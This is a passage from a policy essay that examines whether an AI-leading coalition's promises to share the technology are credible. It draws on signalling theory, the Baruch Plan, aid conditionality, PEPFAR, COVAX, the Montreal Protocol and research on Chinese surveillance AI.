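The leader then offers to let a council of other countries decide who may buy its chips. This is risky even for a leader that means to share, because the council might decide badly, so only 18 of the 30 sharers would make the offer. An exploiter would lose its best means of pressure, so only 7 of the 70 exploiters would make it. Of the 25 leaders that make the offer, 18 are sharers, so the official's estimate rises to 72 per cent. If the leader had refused, the estimate would have fallen to 16 per cent, because only 12 of the 75 leaders that refuse are sharers.

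In general, let t be the observer's trust beforehand, a the chance that a sharer would do the act, and b the chance that an exploiter would. After seeing the act, the observer's trust is:

ta / (ta + (1 − t)b)

If a and b are equal, as they are for a free promise, this is just t.

### How much to risk

Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) concludes that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation. Rosato and other sceptics reply that the right amount of risk hardly ever exists, because exploiters will fake small gestures and even well-meaning states will be afraid to make large ones.

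*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) tested Kydd's answer. In Kydd's model, two players each choose twice whether to cooperate or defect, and each sees the other's first choice before making the second. Neither knows whether the other is well-meaning or an exploiter.

| What happens | Payoff to a well-meaning player | Payoff to an exploiter |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
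| It defects and the other cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates and the other defects | −1 | −1 |

Let the first round matter α times as much as the second, and let t be the chance that the other player is well-meaning. An exploiter that cooperates in the first round gives up α, whatever the other player does. In return, it may fool a well-meaning player into cooperating in the second round, which is worth 2t on average. So the exploiter fakes good intentions only if α is less than 2t.

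A well-meaning player gains α by cooperating with another of its kind and loses α by cooperating with an exploiter. It also expects to gain 2t from honest cooperation in the second round. It takes the risk if α(1 − 2t) is at most 2t.

If t is one third, any α between two thirds and 2 leads well-meaning players to cooperate and exploiters to defect, so each player's first move shows which type it is. If t is only 10 per cent, α has to lie between 0.20 and 0.25. Kydd is right that a suitable first step always exists, but two states that deeply distrust each other have to start small and have very little room for error.

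Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, almost all of them students, play the game for money. As Kydd predicted, pairs of well-meaning players cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes were middling. Cooperation was also a better sign of good intentions when the stakes were higher. Well-meaning players made less than 60 per cent of the cooperative first moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 per cent at the highest. But when players started with a trust of one third, well-meaning pairs still ended in conflict 60 to 80 per cent of the time at middling stakes. The experiment also doesn't test Rosato's problem of changing governments, because players' intentions stayed the same between rounds.

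*Price of Peace* (2020) found that a costly signal is most likely to change the minds of those who need reassurance least, so it can drive opinions further apart. An American concession might reassure the officials in Beijing who already favour cooperation and leave the others as suspicious as before.

Kydd and Rosato disagree even about Mikhail Gorbachev, whom Kydd discusses as a leader who tried to reassure the West. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 soldiers, and he asked for nothing in return. In a later book, Rosato argues that the two superpowers still mistrusted each other and competed for advantage at the end of the Cold War. Western governments learned a good deal about Gorbachev from his concessions, but they couldn't know who would govern Russia 20 years later.

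### The Baruch Plan

In 1946, the United States offered to give up its monopoly on atomic weapons. Bernard Baruch, Truman's negotiator, presented the offer to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. In his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic work, starting with the raw materials, and would promote peaceful uses. He took most of this from an earlier American report, which, according to OSTI's *International Control*, deliberately left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch added penalties that no member of the Security Council could veto.

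Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed nearly the reverse order.

| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| First | Countries agree on a treaty with inspections and penalties that nobody can veto | Countries agree to ban the production and use of atomic bombs |
| Next | The authority surveys the world's uranium and takes control of mines and plants in stages | They destroy existing bombs within three months |
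| Last | The United States stops making bombs, disposes of those it has and hands over its knowledge | They set up a system of control and keep the veto |

*The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, traces each side's reasons. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home after the war and relied on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept its large army. Vannevar Bush, who had overseen American wartime science, argued that giving up the bomb in one step would leave the Soviet Union the stronger power. Truman told Baruch that America should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that nobody else could arm. Dean Acheson of the State Department expected the first stage to show whether other countries would cooperate, and the United States would go no further if they didn't.

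The Soviet government saw a plan that would expose its territory to foreign inspectors at once and gave no date for American disarmament. During the transition, all the working plants would be in the United States, which would keep its advantage if the arrangement broke down. The Soviet Union could also expect to lose votes in any international body. That December, ten members of the commission voted to approve its report, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), Stalin was not going to accept a plan that limited Soviet sovereignty. *You Need to Know About the Baruch Plan*, an essay on LessWrong that applies the episode to superintelligence, calls the American side of the bargain a "pinky promise".

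By Kydd's standard, Stalin could learn little from the offer. An American government that meant to keep its monopoly could have made it as easily as one that meant to disarm, since neither would have given up a bomb until controls were working everywhere. Stalin would have learned more if the United States had stopped making bombs during the talks. Instead it kept adding to its arsenal, and 17 days after Baruch's speech it tested an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific.

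Gromyko's offer was no better, since he wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs before anyone could inspect Soviet laboratories, where Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945. In November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies under the Security Council, where he had a veto. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, cautions that he may not have thought an agreement possible or even desirable. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and thought Stalin had understood that Truman would not either.

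The Baruch Plan is therefore not a fair test of costly signals, because neither government sent one. If Gromyko was right, a costly signal would probably have failed anyway, since reassurance only works on a state that would rather cooperate once it feels safe. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) think the talks failed for so many reasons that no single one was decisive. They also think the American administration had given up any hope of agreement by the middle of 1946, about when Baruch was speaking.

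### The McMahon Act

Britain had much better reason than the Soviet Union to trust the United States. British scientists had helped build the bomb, and Britain had written promises of cooperation. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed at Quebec in August 1943 to cooperate on atomic energy during the war, and a year later they signed a second document promising full collaboration after it. In November 1945 Truman agreed in principle to "full and effective cooperation".

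Wu recounts that in April 1946 Truman told the British he took this phrase to cover only basic science, and that the United States would not help them build or run atomic plants. In August Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, known as the McMahon Act, which made it illegal for American officials to honour the agreements as Britain understood them.

Roosevelt may well have meant what he signed. But he died in April 1945, the agreements were secret, and most members of Congress did not know about them when they passed the law. Truman's officials also had a respectable reason for backing out of sharing with an ally. Public talks on international control of atomic energy for everyone's benefit were about to begin, and the officials thought they could not keep such an agreement secret under the new United Nations Charter.

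Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one in 1952. The United States resumed close nuclear cooperation in 1958, the year after Britain's first hydrogen bomb tests. By then, Britain needed less help and had more to offer.

This case supports Rosato's argument about changing governments. Even if Churchill had known Roosevelt's intentions perfectly, he would not have known what Congress would do in 1946. The case also complicates the claim that democracies make safer leaders because they can correct their mistakes. Congress was free to decide that sharing atomic secrets was a mistake, and British voters had no say. American AI policy can change as quickly. The Trump administration moved to repeal Biden's AI diffusion rule before it had taken effect.

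Britain may have been wrong to rely on what American leaders wanted instead of on something they could not easily take back. A treaty that the Senate had approved would have been harder to abandon than a secret agreement between two leaders, and an atomic plant on British soil would have been even harder to take away.

### What would count for AI

The same two questions apply to anything a coalition might do to show that it will share AI: how much would an exploiter lose by doing it, and could the coalition later undo it?

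| Act before the lead is secure | What an exploiter would lose | Can the leader undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Essays, speeches and voluntary declarations | Almost nothing | Yes, at once |
| Cheap access to models in the leader's own data centres | Little, and it gains dependent customers | Yes, at once |
| Binding votes for other countries on membership and chip licences | Its main means of pressure | Only by openly breaking a treaty |
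| Foreign inspectors in its laboratories and data centres | The ability to prepare in secret | Only by openly expelling them |
| Copies of models, and computing centres that other countries control | Part of the lead itself | Hardly at all |

Sharing is better evidence of good intentions if it happens before the coalition has won, when every vote or chip it hands over makes winning a little less certain. After winning, even a coalition that meant to exploit others would give away things it no longer needed.

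Amodei's programme of June 2026 does better on this test than his 2024 essay. Members would share chips freely, and a chip is hard to take back once it is in another country's data centre. But he still gives members no vote on membership. Letting outside evaluators into Anthropic, as he promised in September, would give the world some evidence of the company's caution but much less about sharing, because an exploiter that feared losing control of its own AI might welcome evaluators too.

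Compliance is also harder to verify for AI than for nuclear technology, as Zaidi and Dafoe note. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* warns that there may be no technical way to verify limits on advanced AI. Even perfect inspections would show only what the leading state was building, not whom it would share the technology with.

The most convincing thing a leading state could do is hand over copies of its best models, but O'Keefe and Amodei both have safety reasons for preferring access that the leader can withdraw. A leader that sincerely meant to share would therefore have good reason to refuse, and so would an exploiter. In the terms of the Jakarta example, a and b are both close to zero, so the official learns almost nothing from a refusal and cannot easily tell an honest leader's safety precautions from an exploiter's excuses.

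A leader could avoid it by giving away things that are valuable but not very dangerous, such as copies of specialised models for medicine or translation, or help building computing centres that other countries would control. If trust between Washington and Beijing is as low as it seems, Kydd's model suggests starting with gifts of about this size. Binding votes on chip licences could come next, before the coalition had won.

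The order of steps also matters in any agreement with China. Baruch's first stage was a survey of the world's uranium, which would have opened Soviet territory while leaving American bombs alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty, a plan for introducing it in stages, and a discussion of how to find and monitor existing AI chips. The United States has far more of these chips than China. If both countries had to register theirs at the start, the United States would have to reveal more than China, so American participation would be a more convincing signal than Baruch's offer was.

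### The same doubt about rivals

Defenders of a democratic lead can apply the same argument to China. Its intentions are as private as America's and may be harder to read, since it has no free press or opposition party to question its leaders. Talk of "open and inclusive" AI is as easy for Beijing as writing essays is for Amodei. If promises to share can't be verified, neither can promises of restraint, and a country that held back because it trusted its rival would be making the mistake that critics warn the rest of the world against.

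Rosato expects the United States and China to compete intensely if China keeps rising, and he sees little that either could do or say to reassure the other. He does not conclude that Washington should hold back. Like Mearsheimer's realism, his argument is a reason to distrust benevolent hegemony but not to stop seeking the lead.

Critics who want restraint therefore need a proposal that does not depend on trusting either side. Katzke and Futerman propose that the United States and China each check whether the other is building superintelligence, which does not require knowing the other's motives. But *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear case in which major powers restricted a powerful military technology when they had no ready substitute for it.

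The symmetry is less comforting for countries that have no chance of leading. Indonesia, for example, faces two doubtful promises and cannot become the hegemon itself. It can ask each side what it is willing to hand over now, and give very little weight to any offer that starts only after that side has won.

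## What conditional aid and technology transfer delivered

A government weighing a promise to share AI can also look at how earlier promises turned out. Rich countries have shared money, medicine and technology with conditions attached since the 1950s, under many different leaders, and researchers have measured some of the results. Rosato would warn, though, that past behaviour is a poor guide to what a country with a decisive advantage would do.

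### Who gets aid

*Who Gives Foreign Aid to Whom and Why* (Alesina and Dollar, 2000) found that politics and strategy shaped the direction of aid as much as recipients' poverty and policies did. Former colonies and political allies got more aid. Countries that became more democratic also got somewhat more, so donors did reward something they claimed to value. *Bilateral Donors' Aid Allocation Decisions* (Berthélemy and Tichit, 2002), which followed 22 donors and 137 recipients from 1980 to 1999, found that the preference for former colonies shrank after the Cold War.

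Comparisons like these can't easily show that politics caused the aid, because allies differ from other countries in many ways. Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth*, found a cleaner test. Ten of the 15 seats on the United Nations Security Council rotate, and each holder serves two years and then has to leave. Kuziemko and Werker took developing countries' aid from 1946 to 2001 and estimated an equation of this form:

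ln(aid) = b × (1 if on the council, otherwise 0) + country effect + year effect + regional trend

The country effect removes anything permanent about a country, such as its location, and the year effect removes worldwide rises and falls in aid. The coefficient b then measures the difference between a country's aid while it sits on the council and its aid at other times. For American aid, b was 0.466. Since e to the power of 0.466 is about 1.59, a seat raised that aid by about 59 per cent.

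The timing suggests that the United States was paying for votes. In years when newspapers gave the council little coverage, members received essentially no extra American aid, but in the most newsworthy years their aid rose by nearly 170 per cent. Governments campaign for a seat years ahead, so they could hardly have timed their terms to coincide with a crisis. Aid was no higher than usual in the year before a country was elected to the council, and it fell back almost to its old level after the country left. If a seat had only drawn attention to a country's needs, the extra aid should have lasted longer.

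Aid from UN agencies rose by 8 per cent on average, which could easily be chance, but by 53 per cent in the newsworthy years. Most of the effect seemed to come from UNICEF, the children's agency, where Washington has long had great influence.

Kuziemko and Werker did not observe any bargains, so their evidence is circumstantial, but it fits a donor that is generous as long as it needs something. The council members still had some leverage, because they could sell their votes and the United States paid more when those votes mattered more.

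### What tied aid costs

Donors also attach conditions to how recipients spend the money. Recipients must spend tied aid on goods and services from the donor's country. The OECD's *DAC Recommendation on Untying Official Development Assistance* (2001), which the main Western donors and Japan agreed to, puts the increase in a project's cost at 15 to 30 per cent in the worst cases. At those rates, a tied grant of $100 million buys what $77 million to $87 million would buy on the open market.

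The donors promised to untie most kinds of aid to the poorest countries, and in 2020, 91.5 per cent of the aid covered by the agreement was formally open to foreign bidders. Yet about half the value of the contracts awarded in 2019 and 2020 went to suppliers in the donor country. *Strings still attached*, by Eurodad, a network of European campaign groups, put the share at 52 per cent for 2018. Some of those suppliers presumably won because they made the best equipment, so these figures overstate hidden tying.

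Eurodad also found that donors reported 21 per cent of bilateral and EU aid as tied. That is more than you might expect from the OECD's figure, because the agreement leaves out food aid, humanitarian aid, much technical advice and many middle-income countries. Eurodad's *Exposing Tied Aid* reports an average of at least 16 per cent since 2012, or about $175 billion in total.

If the United States paid for poor countries to use American AI models, it would be giving tied aid, which must be spent on the donor country's products. This restriction would cost recipients little until a Chinese or Indian company offered a similar model at a lower price.

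### Structural adjustment

The conditions of structural adjustment have been among the most intrusive and best studied of any aid conditions. From the 1980s, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank lent to governments in economic crisis on condition that they changed their policies, typically by cutting their deficits, opening their markets to foreign trade and capital, loosening regulation and selling state-owned companies. The lenders argued this would restore growth, which would in time pay for better schools and clinics. Critics said the cuts came first and fell on the poor.

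Both sides have trouble proving cause and effect, because governments go to the IMF when their economies are already failing. Child health would probably suffer even if the IMF did nothing.

*Structural adjustment programmes adversely affect vulnerable populations* (Thomson, Kentikelenis and Stubbs, 2017) reviewed research on the health of mothers and children. Eight of the ten studies of child health found harm, one found no effect and one found a benefit. Only four of those eight tried to correct for the fact that countries tend to borrow when they are in trouble. All three studies of mothers' health found harm, but they shared a co-author.

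Pan, Ash and colleagues (2023), in *The International Monetary Fund and Neonatal Mortality Rates, 1985-2018*, thought that the usual statistical method was itself misleading. It can compare a new borrower with a country that borrowed years ago and still feels the effects. They did this instead:

1. They found each year between 1988 and 2013 in which a country entered its first IMF programme since 1985.
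2. They followed those countries from three years before entry to five years after it.
3. They compared them with countries that had never entered a programme and would not do so for at least five more years.
4. They pooled all these comparisons to get an average effect.

A country's first conditional loan programme was associated with a 5.8 per cent higher death rate among newborns. Algeria entered one in 1989, and an effect of average size there would mean 4,308 extra newborn deaths by 1994, although the death rate fell over those years. The effect grew with the number of conditions, and the average borrower had accumulated 177 after five years.

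This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. The usual method gave a much smaller effect that could have been due to chance. The borrowers also seem to have been on a different path from the other countries before they borrowed, though Pan and colleagues report that this difference was no longer significant once they allowed for regional trends.

Results may also depend on whether a study examines the loan or its conditions. Chletsos, Mylonidis and Sintos (2025), in *Healing or Harming*, tried to separate the two effects in 116 developing countries between 2000 and 2013. Taking part in a programme reduced child mortality, as did conditions that required privatisation, while all other conditions together raised it. They suggest that private owners may run water and electricity better, and cite research on Argentina in which child deaths fell by 8 per cent in towns that privatised their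 water. *How to evaluate the effects of IMF conditionality* applies a similar method to education spending in 132 countries and finds that each additional condition reduced it by 0.05 percentage points of national income. If the effect is additive, 20 extra conditions would reduce spending by a full percentage point.

Both studies depend on finding something that changes a country's IMF conditions without affecting its children or schools in any other way. Pan and colleagues, who distrust earlier attempts to do this, found that programmes as a whole did net harm, whereas Chletsos and colleagues think the money helped and most of the conditions hurt.

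Economists also disagree about how IMF programs affect growth. Balima and Sokolova, in *IMF programs and economic growth*, collected 994 estimates from 36 studies and found a positive average effect, with wide variation. Critics object that Balima and Sokolova detected publication bias, in which some results are more likely to be published than others, but did not correct for it. Fernández Salguero (2026), in *IMF Programs and Growth*, has re-examined the question using the same estimates. Pan and colleagues, by contrast, found a 6.9 per cent fall in income per person.

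The IMF Independent Evaluation Office concluded that programmes helped growth compared with no programme, though it called the wider research inconclusive. It also found that about half the programmes it examined fell short of their own growth forecasts by at least half a percentage point a year. Governments had therefore accepted conditions while relying on forecasts that were often too optimistic. This is a reason to be cautious about Amodei's "dream scenario" for developing economies.

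### PEPFAR, and the end of USAID

A donor can keep nearly all the control over an aid programme and still save many lives. In 2003 President George W. Bush launched PEPFAR, the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief, when few Africans with HIV could get the drugs that were keeping Americans alive. The American government chose the countries, set the targets and paid mostly through its own agencies and contractors. By 2024 the programme was supporting treatment for more than 20 million people, and the government credits it with saving about 26 million lives.

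That figure comes from the programme's own modelling, but outside research also found a large effect. A 2012 study in *JAMA* by Eran Bendavid and colleagues compared nine African countries that PEPFAR focused on with 18 that it did not. Between 2004 and 2008, adults in the first group had 16 per cent lower odds of dying, which meant about 740,000 fewer deaths. The United States did not choose the countries at random, so some of the difference may have other causes. Still, the drugs were known to work, and few other causes could explain such a large difference.

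Some of Washington's conditions did much less good than the medicine. Congress at first required that a third of the prevention money go to promoting abstinence until marriage. Nathan Lo, Anita Lowe and Bendavid reported in *Health Affairs* in 2016 that $1.4 billion of such spending had produced no measurable change in sexual behaviour. The programme also initially bought mostly brand-name drugs. After American regulators started approving cheaper generic versions, many of them Indian, the generic share rose from about 15 per cent in 2005 to 89 per cent in 2008, and the same money paid to treat far more people.

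PEPFAR trained health workers and equipped laboratories, so recipients gained some capacity. But many health services still relied on American money for drugs that patients must take every day for life. On 20 January 2025 President Trump froze foreign aid. A waiver soon allowed HIV treatment to continue, but many clinics stayed shut because staff had left or payments had stopped. In March the administration said it had cancelled 83 per cent of the programmes of USAID, the main American aid agency, and on 1 July the State Department absorbed what remained.

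American aid fell by 56.9 per cent in 2025, the largest annual cut by any donor on record, according to the OECD (2026). Recipients could not easily turn to other donors, because Germany, Britain, Japan and France also reduced their aid. The total from the main donors fell by 23.1 per cent, and direct aid to sub-Saharan Africa fell by 26.3 per cent.

Estimates of the deaths are very large and very uncertain. Daniella Cavalcanti and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in the summer of 2025 that USAID's work had prevented 91 million deaths between 2001 and 2021. They projected that the cuts would cause more than 14 million additional deaths by 2030 (with a range of roughly 8 million to 20 million), about 4.5 million of them among children under five. The estimate of past benefits relies on comparing countries that got more aid with countries that got less, which has some of the same problems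 as the research on the IMF. The projection assumes that the cuts last and that nobody makes up the difference. A separate model by Brooke Nichols of Boston University estimated about 600,000 deaths by November 2025. Both death tolls are modeled, and in many of the affected countries nobody records most deaths, but even a small fraction of either would be a catastrophe.

They lost the aid because American voters elected a new president who thought the money was wasted, even though the recipients had not broken any agreement. Members of Amodei's coalition would face the same risk every four years, however well they followed its rules.

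### Atoms for Peace

Atoms for Peace, the model for O'Keefe's plan, offered countries help with civilian nuclear technology if they promised not to use it for weapons. Unlike the Baruch Plan, it went ahead. Dennis and colleagues cite such bargains as successes.

The United States declassified a great deal of research, trained foreign scientists and helped build research reactors abroad. It exported about 25 tons of highly enriched uranium, mostly as reactor fuel, to around 30 countries, and later spent decades trying to recover much of it. The International Atomic Energy Agency was founded in 1957 to spread the technology and inspect how countries used it.

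The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made the offer a treaty commitment. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information, with consideration for developing countries' needs. In return, members without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them. The article sets no quantities, prices or dates, and each supplier decides what is possible.

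The arrangement went badly wrong for the suppliers in India. Canada had given India a research reactor and the United States had provided heavy water to run it, both on the understanding that India would use them peacefully. On 18 May 1974 India, which had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from that reactor and called it a peaceful explosion.

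The suppliers then tightened the rules for everyone. They began meeting in London in 1975 and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agreed to be cautious about exporting technology for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium, even to treaty members that accepted inspections. In 1978 Congress required countries that bought American nuclear fuel, including those with existing contracts, to open all their nuclear sites to inspectors. The United States had agreed in 1963 to fuel India's Tarapur power station for 30 years, but it stopped, and France took over in 1982.

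Developing countries that had complied with the treaty complained that a suppliers' group they did not belong to had narrowed Article IV without consulting them. Their complaint was reasonable, and it became stronger in 2008, when the suppliers exempted India from their main restriction even though India had still not joined the treaty. But the suppliers had good reason for caution. Iraq was a treaty member, and inspectors uncovered its secret weapons programme only after the 1991 Gulf War.

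Civilian nuclear aid may also have encouraged the spread of weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) found that countries with more civilian nuclear agreements were more likely to start a weapons programme. But some of them may have signed the agreements because they already wanted weapons.

Recipient countries gained lasting skills. South Korea started with a small American research reactor in 1962 and in 2009 won a contract to build four large power reactors in the United Arab Emirates. The International Atomic Energy Agency has helped poorer countries provide radiotherapy for cancer, and helped eliminate the tsetse fly from Zanzibar's main island by releasing sterilised males. But most developing countries never got the cheap nuclear electricity that the early speeches had led them to expect, partly because nuclear power was more expensive than those speeches had suggested.

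### COVAX

In 2020 the World Health Organization and two international vaccine bodies set up COVAX to buy Covid-19 vaccines and distribute them worldwide. Rich countries could buy through it, and donors would pay for doses for 92 poorer countries. COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but didn't reach 1 billion until mid-January 2022, when fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. When it closed at the end of 2023, it had shipped nearly 2 billion doses, many of them after the worst of the pandemic had passed.

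COVAX fell behind largely because rich countries had signed their own contracts with manufacturers before it had the money to compete. It also relied heavily on one supplier, the Serum Institute of India. When infections surged in India in the spring of 2021, the government held back vaccine exports until November. Rich countries later donated surplus doses, but often at short notice and close to their expiry dates, so clinics struggled to use them.

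These governments put their own citizens first while vaccines were scarce, as their voters expected. Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* in 2022 that vaccines would have prevented 45 per cent more deaths in low-income countries if each country had reached COVAX's target of vaccinating a fifth of its people by the end of 2021. Even so, Gavi, which helped run COVAX, credits it with preventing at least 2.7 million deaths in the poorer participating countries.

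COVAX supplied vaccine doses but not the ability to make them. In October 2020, India and South Africa asked the World Trade Organization to suspend patents on Covid-19 products, and got a much narrower decision 20 months later. Scientists at Afrigen, a company in Cape Town, used published information to make a small quantity of a vaccine modelled on Moderna's, without Moderna's help. The vaccine came too late to matter much in the pandemic, but making it gave South Africa a skill that suppliers cannot take away.

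### The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund

The most successful of these bargains gave recipients half the control. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries agreed to phase out the ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. China and India held back at first because they had done little to cause the damage and did not want to pay Western companies for the substitutes. Rich countries could not ignore the two countries, because a billion new Chinese and Indian refrigerators using the old chemicals would have undone much of the benefit.

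In 1990 the members therefore created the Multilateral Fund. Rich countries pay into it to cover the extra costs poorer countries face in switching to safer chemicals. Seven developing and seven developed countries sit on its executive committee. If they can't reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority within each group, so neither group can impose a decision on the other. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992.

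The obligations were mutual. Developing countries had to phase out the chemicals, but they had about ten extra years to do it, and the amended treaty states that their ability to comply depends on receiving the money and technology. The protocol also put pressure on countries to join by restricting members' trade in the chemicals with those that stayed out.

The fund has paid out more than $4 billion, and the world has phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-destroying chemicals targeted by the protocol. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by around 2040. The fund was only partly responsible, because substitutes existed and a few large chemical companies were keen to sell them. Equal votes did not solve every problem either. Indian companies complained that the foreign owners of one important substitute would sell the technology only at a very high price,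 or not at all. In 2018 scientists found that someone was again producing a banned chemical, and later research showed that much of the production was in eastern China. Emissions fell after the discovery became public.

### What AI has in common with each

| | Who set the terms | Could the supplier withdraw? | What recipients could do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural adjustment | Lenders, in talks with governments in crisis | Yes, by withholding the next instalment | Disputed; some reforms lasted, some services shrank |
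| PEPFAR | The United States | Yes, and in 2025 it partly did | Run better clinics, often with American money |
| Atoms for Peace | The suppliers, later under a treaty | Fuel and parts, but not knowledge | In a few countries, build reactors or bombs |
| COVAX | International bodies, but manufacturers and rich buyers controlled supply | Yes, by delaying exports | Vaccinate people, but seldom make vaccines |
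| Multilateral Fund | Rich and poorer countries equally | Donors could stop paying, but recipients could then slow down | Make and use safer products |

The number of lives an aid program saved did not depend closely on who controlled it. PEPFAR did much better than its one-sided terms would suggest because it supplied effective treatment for more than 20 years. A good AI doctor or tutor might do the same. The cases differ more in what happened to recipients when the supplier withdrew support. South Korean engineers would have kept their knowledge whatever Washington did, while an HIV patient in Mozambique needed the next delivery of drugs.

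Like nuclear technology, AI has both peaceful and military uses, so one country's misuse could lead suppliers to tighten the rules for all, as India's nuclear test did. But Canada could not switch off the reactor it had supplied to India, whereas a coalition that rents out its models can cut off access to them. The coalition would therefore have less to fear from similar misuse of AI.

The comparison with COVAX depends on whether access to AI would be scarce, as vaccines were. A company can copy a trained model for almost nothing, unlike a vaccine, but running it takes chips and electricity. If a cyberattack or an epidemic made everyone want the best model at once, the country that owned the data centres would probably serve its own hospitals and banks first. O'Keefe's proposal to reserve computing capacity for recipients would help, provided the leader honoured it in a crisis.

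The Multilateral Fund is a better model for funding AI safety than for sharing AI's benefits. A dangerous model built anywhere could harm everyone, much as a refrigerator anywhere could damage the ozone layer, so the leading countries need the others to follow safety rules. They could pay the others' extra costs of following those rules and give recipients half the votes on how to spend the money, without having to hand anyone a dangerous model.

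But AI lacks two things that helped the fund succeed. Manufacturers could replace the old chemicals with safer ones that did the same job, whereas no one yet offers a superintelligence that is known to be safe and as powerful as the risky kind. Scientists could also detect hidden production by sampling the air, but no such test would reveal a secret training run.

Dennis and colleagues point out that the United States shares satellite tracking data even with China, because a collision in orbit endangers everyone's satellites. Warnings about software flaws found by AI might be as easy to share. Dennis and colleagues also note that clean technology transfers under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, often came with intellectual property restrictions, which made it harder for recipients to adapt the technology to local needs. A country that received an AI model without the right to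 modify it would face the same problem.

### Is "colonial pattern" the right description?

The phrase fits structural adjustment best. IMF and World Bank officials in Washington set economic policy for countries too desperate to refuse, and if Pan and colleagues are right, newborns died as a result. Tied aid fits in part, because it also subsidized the donor's own companies.

The comparison to colonialism fits the other programs poorly. Colonial trade was meant to enrich the ruling power, but PEPFAR cost American taxpayers more than $100 billion and mostly benefited Africans. COVAX failed people by leaving them until last, which was unjust but didn't extract wealth from them. In the Multilateral Fund, former colonies won equal power over the money because the rich countries needed their cooperation.

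"Patronage" describes much of the rest more accurately. A patron gives real help, chooses whom to help, expects loyalty and may stop at any time. Rotating members of the Security Council got more aid while their votes were valuable and lost the increase afterwards. The countries that suffered most from the closure of USAID had been relying on American help, not resisting American control, and in 2025 many of their health ministers were asking Washington to continue that help.

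## Is a Western-led AI order the lesser danger?

Even if American sharing turned out to be patronage, the comparative-risk reply would still hold as long as Chinese dominance would be worse. Much of that comparison is about the future, but both governments have past conduct to compare, and researchers have begun to measure how AI helps autocrats.

### How much AI helps an autocrat

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, matched reports of local unrest in China with police purchases of facial-recognition AI. Police bought more in the months after unrest. Forces that had bought more then hired fewer officers and shifted their staffing towards skilled desk jobs.

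Showing that the technology worked is harder, because police buy it where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects the likelihood of protests but is outside police control. Weather that usually encourages protest led to less unrest in places where the police had already built up a stock of AI. AI bought by other branches of government made no such difference.

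Beraja and colleagues caution that AI is not yet the main source of China's political stability. Their data also cover cameras and face matching, while newer systems can read and listen too. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, found that Chinese police, courts and prisons use AI. The government is pushing judges to use it even to recommend sentences. It is also paying for language models in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean to monitor what minorities write and say. Online, AI deletes banned posts within seconds, but more than 100 job advertisements for censors show that companies still need people for political judgement. So far, AI has reduced the Chinese state's need for human enforcers but has not removed it.

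*Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, found that American companies had supplied most of the technology behind China's surveillance system. It also reports that administrators in Xinjiang scored residents out of 100 and deducted points for growing a beard, being aged 15 to 55 or being Uyghur. The United States was well ahead in computing throughout, but its companies sold the tools despite repeated warnings from Congress. Sales slowed sharply from 2019, after public outrage and sanctions. A defender of a Western-led order can call this democratic correction, though it came after about a million people had been detained in camps and prisons.

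China also exports surveillance AI. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) reports 250 Chinese export deals and 215 American ones between 2008 and 2021. The two countries differed more in who bought from them than in how many deals they made.

| Average number of deals per importing country | From China | From the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Strong democracies | 1.6 | 2.4 |
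| Weak democracies and autocracies | 2.2 | 0.8 |

Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy from China in years of unrest, and their political institutions tended to decay at the same time. The purchases may have been part of a wider crackdown rather than its cause. American companies may also not disclose their sales to dictators, but the Chinese pattern still stood out when Beraja and colleagues left American exports out of the comparison. This is the best evidence that Chinese leadership in AI would make repression easier in other countries too.

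### Autocratic and aggressive states

Some of Amodei's critics object that "authoritarian" describes how a government treats its own people, whereas foreigners need to know whether it is aggressive. A government can be brutal at home and cautious abroad. Much of the harm to Chinese citizens would happen whoever led in AI, because police can use facial recognition without a frontier model. An American lead would help those citizens only if it kept better tools from their government or Washington used its leverage on their behalf.

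The political scientist Jessica Weeks argues in *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012) that whether dictatorships start more conflicts depends on who can hold the dictator to account. In her account, civilian officials are warier of war than the officers who sustain a military junta, and a personal ruler answers to nobody. She found that autocracies with powerful civilian elites were no more warlike overall than democracies. *The one book that Obama needs to read right now*, a University of Wisconsin-Madison notice of her later book, gives China as an example of such an autocracy.

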